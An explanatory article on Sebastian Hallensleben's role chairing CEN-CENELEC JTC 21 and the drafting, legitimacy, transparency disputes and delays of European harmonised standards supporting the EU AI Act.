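# Sebastian Hallensleben on European standards for artificial intelligence

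## Hallensleben's roles and how standards complement the AI Act

Sebastian Hallensleben chairs CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the committee that writes Europe's technical standards for artificial intelligence. CEN and CENELEC, which set up the committee in 2021, are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. Much of the committee's work supports the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The Act requires, for instance, human oversight of risky systems, but leaves most of the engineering detail to standards. Hallensleben's views matter mainly because he presides over the writing of that detail, though the national bodies decide it by vote.

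According to his OECD profile (OECD's *Sebastian Hallensleben*), Hallensleben holds a PhD in physics and started out in IT for banks and telecoms companies. He later worked on infrastructure projects for waste, energy and drinking water. At VDE, the German association for electrical, electronic and information technologies, he headed digitalisation and AI and advised the German parliament, federal ministries and the European Commission. In a statement published by CEN-CENELEC (2025), he recalled that his work on AI standards began in an AI ethics group that he and a Chinese colleague convened at the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

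An OECD event page from 2023 lists him as chair of JTC 21, and a 2024 conference page, WAICF's *Sebastian Hallensleben*, still has him at VDE. At the start of 2025 Resaro (2025), which has head offices in Singapore and Munich, announced him as its Chief Trust Officer. The company sells AI testing and evaluation, so his employer now has a commercial interest in how Europe measures AI. He kept the JTC 21 chair, and CEN-CENELEC (2026) named him as chair in August 2026 when it reported on a speech he had given in Shanghai in July.

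### From legal requirement to cited standard

The EU has divided product rules between law and standards since the 1980s, and since 2008 it has called this arrangement the New Legislative Framework. The law states objectives and requirements in general terms, and standards provide technical ways of meeting them. EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI Act standard to complete the whole process.

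1. The law sets a requirement. Article 17 of the AI Act obliges providers of high-risk AI systems to run a quality management system. A system is high-risk if it serves a use the Act lists as risky, such as hiring (Annex III), or belongs to a product that EU law already regulates (Annex I).

2. The Commission issues a standardisation request, a formal order with a list of items and a deadline. Without one, no standard can later gain legal effect, as CEN-CENELEC's *From policy to practice* (2026), a training course for committee officers, makes clear. The request for the AI Act dates from May 2023, and the Commission amended it in June 2025. It covers ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (the procedure for checking a system against the rules).

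3. The committee drafts. Commission officials attend its meetings as counsellors and observers but do not write the text. Where an international standard fits, JTC 21 prefers to adopt it. For quality management none did: the European Commission found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, did not match Article 17, and asked for a new one.

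4. National standards bodies comment and vote. During the public enquiry anyone in a member country can send comments on the draft, including people who do not belong to the national body. The enquiry on EN 18286 closed on 22 January 2026. The committee then works through the comments, and the national bodies approve the final text in a formal vote. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

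5. The Commission assesses the text against the law. An annex to the standard, known as Annex Z, matches its clauses to articles of the regulation. The main review comes after publication, but Commission representatives told JTC 21 in November 2025 that they would also check every requested standard before its public enquiry, as ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports (ETUC is the European trade union confederation). These checks have teeth. After the Commission reviewed the working draft on cybersecurity and listed what was wrong with it, the drafting team set about rewriting the whole document.

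6. The Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, the gazette in which the EU publishes its laws. For EN 18286 it did so through an implementing decision, and the citation took effect on 14 October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) had already called the standard "harmonized" in July, but the legal effect dates only from October.

### Why companies follow a voluntary standard

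Harmonised standards are voluntary, as Hallensleben (2025) stresses in *Generative AI and international standardization*. Organisations that follow one receive a presumption of conformity under EU law, meaning that authorities presume they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, since a public authority that doubts a provider's compliance has to show that the system breaks the rules.

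A provider that does not follow harmonised standards has to work out for itself what the Act means by, for example, adequate robustness, document why its solution is good enough, and hope that the authority agrees. It may well be right, but it pays for the analysis and carries a legal risk that a competitor following the standards does not. This is why Hallensleben calls harmonised standards "effectively a preferred path to compliance", and why it matters much more who writes them than it would for an ordinary voluntary standard.

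The presumption covers only what the text of the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports one harmonised standard in the Official Journal and describes the rest as still under development. A company that sells hiring software could therefore claim the presumption for its quality management, but not yet for its training data or human oversight. Partly because the standards were late, the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

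If suitable standards are not available, the Commission can issue its own technical rules, called common specifications, without the consent of the standards bodies. During an inquiry, the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission whether it would use common specifications to replace deficient AI standards. In October 2026 the Commission proposed to clarify when it may use them in general, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

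### Inside JTC 21

The committee has a Danish secretariat and five working groups. ETUC lists what each had in hand at the end of 2025:

| Working group | Examples of its work |
|---|---|
| WG1, Strategic Advisory Group | Overview of how the standards fit together, consistency between groups, inclusiveness |
| WG2, Operational Aspects | Quality management, risk management, conformity assessment |
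| WG3, Engineering Aspects | Logging, datasets, bias, computer vision, language processing |
| WG4, Foundational and Societal Aspects | Trustworthiness framework (transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness), AI ethics |
| WG5, Cybersecurity Aspects | Cybersecurity specification for AI systems |

In *AI standards and guidelines for European organisations*, a talk to Danish organisations, Hallensleben (2025) said that about 200 experts from some 25 countries work directly in JTC 21, with more than 1,000 others at national level. The national experts sit in mirror committees, which follow the European drafts and decide how their country will comment and vote. He gave a figure of just over 140 direct experts in his Cambridge paper, finished in late 2024, so the committee seems to have grown by about 40 per cent within a year. He calls the work the largest standardisation effort Europe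 has seen, and attributes its size to the breadth of interests involved, the range of applications and the high profile of AI.

JTC 21 reuses as much as it can of the work of SC 42, the AI committee that ISO and the IEC, the two main international standards organisations, have run since 2018. The United States and China both participate in SC 42. Reusing its work saves time and keeps European and international rules close together. JTC 21 adopted the international standard on AI terminology, for example, but decided to write European texts for risk management and the trustworthiness framework.

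Hallensleben also describes friction between standardisation requests and the way standards are normally developed. Normally, companies see some value in a common rule and their experts propose one. A standardisation request comes from above, with a fixed list of standards and a deadline. Experts who have spent their careers choosing their own topics and pace do not always welcome this.

### The argument from expertise and speed

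Why split the work at all? Hallensleben argues that lawmakers lack specialist technical knowledge, and that they need years to develop, propose and negotiate a complex regulation while the technology moves on. International standards bodies, he writes, generally have no shortage of specialists and in many cases can work somewhat faster than legislators. So the legislature should say what society wants from a product, and engineers should say how to achieve it. (He accepts that committees need a legitimacy of their own for this, and derives it from consensus among all the affected groups.)

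The point about expertise is plausible, since few members of a parliament could specify a test for the robustness of a neural network. But a committee has that expertise only if experts take part, and in November 2025 Commission representatives told JTC 21 that a shortage of technical expertise explained much of its delay.

The point about speed fits the AI Act badly. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021 and the EU published it in July 2024, a little over three years later. Almost three and a half years passed between the standardisation request of May 2023 and the first citation in October 2026, which covered one standard for one of ten areas. JTC 21's own management gave three to five years as the usual time for a European harmonised standard in CEN-CENELEC's *Status of JTC 21 Activities* (2024), and the Commission now wants to cut the average for standard-setting from six years to four.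 Hallensleben hedged his claim, and he made it about global bodies, not JTC 21. Still, the stronger argument for his division of labour is probably that a committee can revise a standard when the technology changes without anyone having to reopen the law.

### Harmonised standards and the Code of Practice

The AI Act also regulates general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and for these the EU took another route. The AI Office, the Commission's department for the Act, organised the drafting of a Code of Practice. Hallensleben regularly sets the two instruments side by side, and the comparison in his September 2025 slides runs roughly as follows:

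| | Harmonised standards | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Helps to implement | Articles 8 to 15, on high-risk AI systems | Articles 53 and 55, on general-purpose models |
| Technology | All types of AI | Generative AI only |
| Place in the value chain | Late | Early |
| Process | General CEN-CENELEC rules, with input from other standards bodies and feedback from the Commission | Custom process under the AI Office, with outside facilitators |
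| Who decides | National standards bodies in about 25 countries | The AI Office |

In the "value chain" row, a company that trains a model would look to the Code, while one that builds, say, an exam-grading tool on top of it would look to the standards.

His statement about who decides is incomplete. The national bodies control the text of a standard, but the Commission decides what to request and whether the result gains legal effect. The range of articles, 8 to 15, is also a simplification, because the only standard cited so far concerns Article 17.

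The slide omits a more consequential difference. The European Commission presents the codes as practical tools similar to standards, but says that they do not bring the presumption of conformity, and the European Parliament makes the same distinction. A model provider that follows the Code has good evidence to show the AI Office, but the burden of proof does not shift. Hallensleben describes both instruments as voluntary, with a special status as "the path to AI Act compliance with legal certainty", which overstates the legal certainty that the Code provides.

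In May 2025, Hallensleben (2025) forecast in *Harmonised standards for the AI Act in the European and OECD context* that a standardisation request based on the Code would get under way in the second half of that year. By October 2026, the Commission had not issued any request for standards on general-purpose models.

### Generative AI on the committee's agenda

In his Cambridge paper, Hallensleben wrote that JTC 21 did not have "a single work item" on the specifics of generative AI. He explained that the Commission published its draft request in May 2022, before the proposed Act mentioned generative AI, and that the formal request of 2023 did not mention it either. The committee then spent its time working on the requested items to meet their deadline. With the AI Office about to produce its Code, it was unclear what role would be left for JTC 21.

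Two further reasons also apply outside Europe. Standardisation usually starts once a technology is fairly stable, and generative AI was not yet at that stage. The engineers who know it best work for companies like OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. He described these companies as absorbed in competition and unlikely to spare engineers for committee work.

The claim that there was no work item was slightly too strong. *Information technology*, a project record from the German standards body DIN, lists a JTC 21 item that adds generative AI to the international terminology standard. It started on 4 May 2024, five months before he submitted the paper. A second item, which started later that month, makes the same addition to a standard on machine-learning systems. Both items originated in SC 42 and deal with concepts and definitions, so they barely weaken his larger point that nobody was writing requirements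 or tests for generative AI.

Since then little has changed. The terminology amendment went through its European public enquiry between September and November 2025, and by December SC 42's members had approved both amendments with comments. In early 2024 JTC 21's management had expected a revised request to add generative AI and sustainability, but the Commission's list still has only the original ten items. The general standards still cover a high-risk system that contains a generative model, because they apply to all types of AI.

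Hallensleben also listed topics that future standards might cover, including test methods, energy and resource consumption, licences for training on public web content, and watermarks for AI-generated material. The Commission has again chosen a code of practice for marking AI-generated content, and started work on it in November 2025.

Foundation models have kept improving since Hallensleben's paper, where he suggested in passing that their capabilities "might have started to level off". Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, have made large gains on hard mathematics and programming benchmarks. This rather helps his main argument, because if standards have to wait for a technology to settle, the committees have not yet had a chance to write them for generative AI.

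### The OECD parallel

Hallensleben's other long-running post is at the OECD, where he co-chairs the expert group on AI Risk and Accountability. In 2023 he co-chaired OECD work on a predecessor topic, the classification and risk assessment of AI systems. The OECD also lists him in its expert groups on AI incidents and AI futures.

He sees the OECD's work as similar to the EU framework. The OECD has long published guidance on due diligence, the steps by which a multinational company should find and deal with the harm its business may cause. His group worked on extending this guidance to AI. His Cambridge paper described a plan for the OECD to state high-level requirements for AI governance and point to existing standards and frameworks as ways of meeting them. His May 2025 slides give the guidance the same position that the New Legislative Framework has in Europe, and list some documents it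 could reference, such as the AI risk framework of the US standards institute NIST and ISO 31000 on risk management.

The OECD guidance resembles the EU system in structure, with general expectations on one level and technical documents on another, but not in legal force. Hallensleben says there can be no direct equivalent of the EU system without international regulatory institutions. Under the OECD guidance, no authority cites standards, and a company that follows one gains no presumption of conformity.

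Hallensleben expected governments to agree and publish the *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* in 2025, but it came out on 19 February 2026, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026). It helps companies that develop or use AI to apply the OECD's earlier guidelines for multinational enterprises and its AI Principles. The OECD aimed to make the guidance interoperable with other risk frameworks "where possible", and planned an online tool for comparing national frameworks with it. Civil society groups had pressed for more. OECD Watch, the network of organisations that monitors the multinational enterprise guidelines, called the guidance a useful resource in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, but was disappointed that it does not identify the many risks AI poses to people and the environment.

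## Whether standards committees have the legitimacy to fill in the law

A legislature that leaves the detail of a law to standards committees hands part of its power to people whom nobody elected. In his Cambridge paper, Hallensleben writes that standardisation "is not democratic", even though voting plays a role in it, and he derives its legitimacy from consensus and inclusion instead. Consensus means that a committee keeps working on a draft until most stakeholders can agree on it. There is no exact threshold, but he says people generally take "most" to mean close to unanimity. Inclusion means that a committee must include the full range of groups that a standard will affect. Its officers, particularly the chair and the secretary, have a duty to contact missing groups and try to bring them into the work.

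Hallensleben (2026), in *Standards as a pathway to AI Act compliance and beyond*, a talk he gave in Nicosia in January, put this in terms of two deliverables. The visible one is a set of consistent technical documents. The invisible one is the consensus of "all relevant stakeholders", which gives the documents their legitimacy. He named five divisions, among others, that the consensus has to bridge:

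- the safety and security communities
- EU and non-EU companies
- companies that provide AI systems and organisations that deploy them
- large and small companies
- industry and civil society

If consensus works as he describes, it answers much of the complaint about who has the most seats. A parliamentary majority can outvote everyone else, but in a committee that needs near-unanimity, a few consumer or trade union experts could in principle hold up a text that fifty company experts like.

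Hallensleben concedes that practice falls short of this. Some large companies employ full-time standards experts because they see a strategic advantage in it. Experts from universities and civil society often have to fit the work around other duties and may struggle to pay for travel. The full-time experts know the intricate procedures best, so they find it easier to advance their employers' agendas. He says this tempers the legitimacy of standardisation "to some extent", which probably understates the problem. Near-unanimity protects a group only while it has someone in the meetings who keeps objecting, and that takes the money, time and skill that he says are unequal. Deadlines add to the pressure. CEN and CENELEC's decision in October 2025 to speed up the late AI standards drew a protest.

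### Who attends

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying, drew on social media, public documents and interviews with more than ten people active in AI standard-setting for *Bias baked in* (2025). The group identified 143 members of JTC 21. According to Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, 54 of them represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55 per cent. Almost a quarter of these came from US companies, including four people each from Microsoft and IBM. Civil society made up 9 per cent. The group concluded that large technology companies were helping to create permissive standards that could hollow out the AI Act.

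The count is weaker than it looks. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), written just before the report came out, put the number of registered members at more than 200. If it was exactly 200, the 57 people whom the campaigners did not find could move the business share anywhere between 39 and 68 per cent. Hallensleben's own figure at about that time was just over 140, so perhaps many registered members were not active. (The committee's apparent growth during 2025 may then be partly a difference in counting.)

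In the same response the Commission accepted that industry was in the majority, and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. But a year later, in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

Both claims could be true, because the categories differ. Corporate Europe Observatory counted consultants as business, while a consultant who fills in a questionnaire might well choose "independent". Without the 24 consultants, the group's figure for business drops from 55 to 38 per cent. The true business share therefore depends largely on whom the consultants work for, and the group wants them to disclose their clients. The Commission's reply doesn't give a response rate or define "independent", and the public cannot access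 the online platform where the results are kept.

A list of the experts, their employers, their clients and the meetings they attended would settle the matter, but the Commission does not have one either. The platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert.

### The Task Group on Inclusiveness

The Task Group on Inclusiveness, the committee's main answer to criticism of its membership, produced the questionnaire. Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents smaller firms, and the trade union confederation ETUC started the group in January 2023. An ETUC representative chairs it, and the consumer organisation ANEC recently supplied a co-chair. Civil society organisations, a few industry representatives and Commission officials attend its monthly meetings. The group helps to publish a newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers at the time of the Commission's reply.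 CEN and CENELEC said their efforts to inform the public about the AI standards went beyond what is customary.

ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) shows outsiders which projects exist and how far they have got, but not what the drafts contain, because all ongoing projects are confidential. It refers readers who want details to their national standards body. The task group has also proposed measures to make the committee more inclusive, but these are on the closed platform too.

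Public money offsets some of the inequality that Hallensleben describes. According to the European Commission, the EU gives SBS an average of €1.65 million a year, ANEC €1.37 million, the environmental coalition ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000. These sums cover all their work on standards, not just AI. SBS leads WG2, which drafts several of the main standards, and ANEC has experts in every working group. ECOS seems to follow the work only from a distance. The Commission admits that such organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process and with a lack of standardisation skills.

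This is fairly good evidence that JTC 21 includes the groups Hallensleben says it must include. It is weaker evidence that the officers fulfil their duty to seek those groups out, since the Commission credits the task group to SBS and ETUC, not to the chair or secretary.

### Who votes

Only the national standards bodies vote on the final text. Companies such as Microsoft, campaign groups, ETUC and the Commission's observers have no vote of their own, even if they have experts in JTC 21. A head count of JTC 21 is therefore a poor guide to voting power, and the membership of the national mirror committees matters more.

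According to Kroet, Corporate Europe Observatory found that experts representing corporate interests made up 56 per cent of the total in France, 50 per cent in the United Kingdom and 58 per cent in the Netherlands. If these countries are typical, business is about as well represented at national level as the campaigners found it to be in JTC 21. But three countries out of about 25 are a small sample, and the figures do not show how a committee arrived at its position or whether its corporate members agreed with one another.

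Settling this question would require knowing who sits on each mirror committee and how each national body voted and commented on a given standard. The votes would also provide a rough test of Hallensleben's consensus, since a text that passed with several countries against it would be hard to describe as close to unanimous.

### Who shapes the text

Influence over wording is the hardest of the three to observe, and it probably matters most. Tracing it would require successive versions of a standard, the comments on each, who made them and how the drafting team responded. The rules of CEN and CENELEC keep nearly all of this inside the organisations. Working documents should not leave the bodies that take part in the work, and a code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about each other's identity and affiliation.

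The visible evidence suggests that the European Commission has considerable influence, although its officials attend as observers. It had seven officials registered with JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. The Commission also rejected ISO/IEC 42001, which suggests that industry does not simply get its way. Adopting that standard would have been easy for companies that already used it, but it deals with risks to the organisation rather than the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that concern the Act.

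But the Commission also says that it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard as long as the text meets the legal requirements. That leaves room for choices that favour one side. Hallensleben pointed to an important one in comments for the campaigners' report: standards bodies tend to prescribe a process more than a specific outcome. According to Kroet, he said this "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder". A provider can follow every required process, put the CE mark on its system (the sign that a product meets EU rules) and still sell a system that discriminates.

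This makes the problem of legitimacy more awkward. Suppose a standard requires the maker of hiring software to measure bias and document the result, but sets no limit. The committee then avoids a political decision it has no mandate to make, and leaves the maker to decide how much bias is acceptable.

Under the Commission's assessment checklist, by contrast, requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices, tests should be reproducible, and rules should cover the product itself rather than the company's competence. Under the same checklist, drafters should avoid interpreting the law. It is hard to see how a committee could set a limit for bias without interpreting what the Act requires.

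### The 2024 court ruling on access to standards

Campaigners who want the committee's papers made public rely on two judgments of the EU Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court held that the Commission must monitor the work of the standards organisations in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (5 March 2024), two organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, which standards bodies normally sell. EU law allows the Commission to refuse access to a document to protect commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. The Court found such an interest because harmonised standards form part of EU law through their legal effects, and the rule of law requires free access to the law.

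The European Commission reads the judgment narrowly, to mean that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. On that reading, the public gained a right of access to EN 18286 when the Journal cited it in October 2026, but has no right of access to drafts of the other AI standards. Nor would it have a right to see agendas, minutes or experts' contributions. The Commission argues that releasing these would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

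The European Ombudsman was more cautious. *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman's letter of April 2026, points out that the Court ruled on finished standards and took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. That seems right, so the judgment neither gives the campaigners what they want nor rules it out. The Commission's line between drafts and law is coherent, but it means the right of access begins only when the drafting is over. The public enquiry partly makes up for this, though it does not reveal who wrote which clause.

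### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the European Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of WG2. The Commission replied in August that the responsible department did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held no documents on affiliations. But according to the Commission, JTC 21 uploads its minutes to an online platform after each meeting, and a number of Commission officials have access to the committee's folders there, so they can apparently read minutes that the public cannot obtain from them.

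By then the group had complained to the Ombudsman, on 16 July. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, make the minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests. It modelled these demands on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups.

Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened case 1974/2025/MIK in September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she observed that the AI standards would involve "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. The Commission had earlier said that it was not responsible for what the standards organisations produce or how they produce it, and she found this difficult to reconcile with the case law.

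The Commission partly conceded that point in its reply of February 2026. It accepted responsibility for monitoring the work in detail and checking the final drafts, but maintained that private organisations should do the drafting. It rejected the expert-group model, arguing that requiring members to declare that they have no conflict of interest would exclude the companies that build AI systems, along with their expertise. This is a good reason not to copy that requirement, but it does not justify keeping affiliations confidential, because an engineer can name her employer and stay on the committee. The Commission's only comment on disclosure was that someone would have to assess its effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

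Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a summary of the case, reports that she found no maladministration. She thought the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards organisations accountable, reviewed their texts meaningfully and was working to involve more of civil society. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make those organisations more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Two days later her office publicised the request in a news item, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

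The Ombudsman did not uphold the campaigners' charge of maladministration, but she gave them some support on transparency. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, and she supervises EU institutions, not private bodies like CEN and CENELEC. Her decision does not establish whether the membership of JTC 21 is balanced.

### Taking contested questions away from committees

Full transparency would not satisfy every critic. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) argued that standards bodies "seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy" for the interpretive decisions that the AI Act would leave to them. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), the European consumer organisation BEUC recommends that the EU define areas where standards may not underpin legislation, such as the definition of ethical values or of fundamental rights, and these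 limits would apply even to a perfectly balanced committee.

Karen Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, propose a two-track procedure to address this objection, described in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The standards organisations would keep standards that mainly make products work together or provide minimum levels of health and safety. The Commission would issue common specifications, after an open and participatory process, where the interests of other groups conflict directly with those of the provider, or where protecting those groups is politically contested. Yeung and Shaw consider the AI Act standards a good example of this second type, and argue that well-resourced companies can otherwise weaken the protection of everyone else.

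The proposal would give value judgements to an institution that answers to the European Parliament. But many AI standards mix technical questions with value judgements. A test for bias, for example, needs both statistics and a view of fairness. Yeung and Shaw themselves call for more work on the criteria for separating the two. The Commission would also still need engineers from the companies, and its process would not necessarily be more open than JTC 21's. On Hallensleben's reasoning, its text might lack the second deliverable, the agreement of the groups that have to live with it. It might work better for JTC 21 to write the test methods and for the Commission to set only the politically contested limits.

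The European Commission replied to the Ombudsman that it was not then planning common specifications for the AI Act, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It has since proposed replacing the 2012 regulation that governs European standardisation. The proposed changes include new requirements on transparency and inclusivity, according to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), a commentary for the open source advocacy group OpenForum Europe. The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text.

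## Why the standards were late and whether the law should have waited

The AI Act standards were late, but their deadline was probably never realistic. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by 30 April 2025, which left a little under two years for work that usually takes three to five. JTC 21 also had to begin while the Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the Act, whose final text appeared only in July 2024.

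By 1 August 2024, when the Act entered into force, Hallensleben had told the news service MLex that the standards would probably miss their April deadline. *Deadline for AI standards to be postponed, EU standards chief says* (Brandstätter, 2024) put completion at the end of 2025. In April 2025 CEN-CENELEC said the work would extend into 2026 (Kroet, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). The Commission nevertheless amended its request that June to set a deadline of August 2025, which the European Parliament also lists as missed. The standards bodies had already publicly ruled out that date, so it gave companies no indication of when to expect a standard.

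Hallensleben gave more detailed timelines in two sets of slides. One is from *The Role of European Standardization for AI*, a talk he gave in Norway in May 2025 (Hallensleben, 2025), and the other is from a talk to Danish organisations. The Danish slides are dated September but describe the public enquiry on quality management as already under way. The enquiry opened on 30 October, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue record, *prEN 18286*, so he probably updated the slides in the autumn.

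| Date of forecast | What he expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Standards complete by the end of 2025 | The first came out in July 2026 |
| May 2025 | Most public enquiries start from the third quarter of 2025 | The first opened on 30 October 2025 |
| Autumn 2025 | Most enquiries start between November 2025 and February 2026 | The drafts on risk management and logging reached that stage in May 2026 |

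All three forecasts were too optimistic, even though he knew the drafts better than almost anyone. The slides also show how the delay shortened the time companies would have to prepare. In May he expected the drafts to have mature content by early 2026, which left about half a year before the high-risk obligations were due to apply in August. In the autumn he expected mature content in the second quarter, which left between one and four months. Next to the timeline he listed what a company had to do by August: find its AI applications, sort them by risk, plan the work and carry it out. In the autumn version he added a question mark to the August 2026 deadline.

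### Hallensleben's diagnosis and its rivals

He attributes the delay partly to technical difficulties. JTC 21 is standardising at the frontier of research, so some topics have no settled practice to write down. The documents also depend on one another, and experts from product safety and cybersecurity bring different concepts to them. The committee set up a coherence group to find contradictions between the drafts.

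The AI Act itself added difficulties. Experts read it in different ways and disagreed about what a standard must contain before the Commission will cite it. Hallensleben also reports "attempts to re-negotiate the AI Act through standards". For example, someone who lost the argument over human oversight in Parliament could reopen it as a dispute over the wording of a clause. Hallensleben proposes involving the AI Office closely, having the Commission's research centre write papers on controversial topics, and assessing the drafts directly rather than through consultants.

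Hallensleben also attributes the delay to the participants' behaviour. Between them, they wanted standards that were perfect, lightweight, consistent, timely and detailed, and some put their own interests above the need to compromise in time. He names nobody, so outsiders cannot check this part of his explanation.

Finally, the international standards did not fit the AI Act well. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, treats risk as uncertainty, whereas the Act needs the definition used in product safety, which Hallensleben gives as harm multiplied by the probability of harm. In September 2024, about seven months before the original deadline, ETUC reported that JTC 21 had declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC. That decision probably avoided a bad fit, but it left more drafting to be done in Europe with little time remaining.

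Adam Leon Smith, one of the independent experts leading the work, attributed the delay mainly to complexity, such as having to protect fundamental rights while staying aligned with international standards. In an interview with Bertuzzi (2025), *We can't 'timebox' EU’s AI standard setting, expert warns*, he called it an "oversimplification" to say that large technology companies were delaying the standards on purpose. He thought the committee should take the time it needs to reach consensus.

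Hallensleben and Smith disagree less than it seems, because neither accuses large companies. They differ on whether people could have compromised sooner. A firm deadline might have moved people who were holding out for their own interests, but if the questions were simply hard, it would have produced a worse text or none. Smith later described heated debates about working methods, participation rules and governance in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, so he does not think the difficulties were purely technical.

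The Commission had a third explanation, the shortage of technical expertise. The state of the drafts in December 2025, as ETUC described it, suggests that each explanation was right about some of the documents:

- On risk management, the working group was reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider points in the draft, which looks like disagreement.
- On datasets, the group had no working draft yet and was asking for more contributions, which looks like a shortage of people.
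- On cybersecurity, the rewrite that followed the Commission's review came two and a half years after the request, which looks like a late discovery of what the Commission would accept.

The shortage of people is partly a question of money. The European Commission's *General FAQ* mentions several grants to CEN-CENELEC for the AI standards, and such grants can pay for outside experts where expertise is missing. Hallensleben lists more kinds of people a committee needs than the Commission does. Besides AI specialists, he includes people who know standardisation procedure or fields such as health and energy, people who can write, and people who can build consensus, a skill he emphasises with two exclamation marks.

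### The October 2025 measures and the protest

In mid-October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee the individual committees, changed the beginning and end of the usual procedure for the late AI standards.

The boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts who were already active. This group would finalise the six most delayed drafts and send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". The public enquiry would go ahead as usual. If the outcome was positive, CEN and CENELEC could skip the formal vote and publish, and JTC 21 would address the comments in the next version of the standard. The boards wanted the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026.

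A week later, leaders of several of the AI standards asked the two organisations to restore the consensus-building process, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). They objected to having handpicked experts finish the drafts, arguing that this broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. They were running the projects themselves, so their protest is hard to attribute to ignorance of the time pressure.

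CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* defends the package as exceptional and temporary. It points out that the working groups would still see each draft and all national members and stakeholders could take part in the enquiry. Commission representatives backed the decision at the committee's November meeting.

The defence is more convincing for the drafting group than for the missing vote. A few people can often write a clearer text than a hundred, and the others could still object. But if a consumer organisation noticed during the enquiry that a bias test overlooked disabled applicants, its comment would have to wait for the next version. The Commission might already have cited the first version, in which case companies following the flawed test would be presumed to comply with the law. The Commission's own check might catch the problem,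 but the enquiry is meant to make relying on that check unnecessary.

Hallensleben comes closest to taking a side on his slides, where he lists "procedural exceptions" among the remedies for time pressure. He presents them, along with extra secretarial help, as a way to gain "more time for consensus building". This reads as support for exceptions in general, though the slides don't mention the drafting group or the protest. His reasoning makes sense for skipping a formal step at the end, if that leaves more time for discussion beforehand. It applies less well to handing the discussion itself to a smaller group, particularly since he bases the legitimacy of standards on consensus.

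In November 2025 JTC 21 also adopted a new calendar that "strictly timeboxed" the resolution of comments, which Smith had warned against. The calendar soon slipped. The first part of the trustworthiness framework, covering logging, transparency and human oversight, was due to enter enquiry on 23 January 2026. The committee later split it into three, and the logging part reached enquiry on 28 May, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. Smith's warning looks sound on this evidence, although the Commission's checks before each enquiry may also have caused delays.

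### A few more months or a long suspension

Hallensleben's clearest public statement on postponing the law is *Don't abandon our values*, an opinion piece he wrote with Kai Zenner, who runs the office of Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament. Writing when the Commission was reportedly considering a pause, they accepted that the Act needed simplification, clarification and some recalibration, and that a few more months to prepare for the high-risk obligations "might even be imperative". But they called it a major strategic error to use this as a reason to suspend enforcement over the long term.

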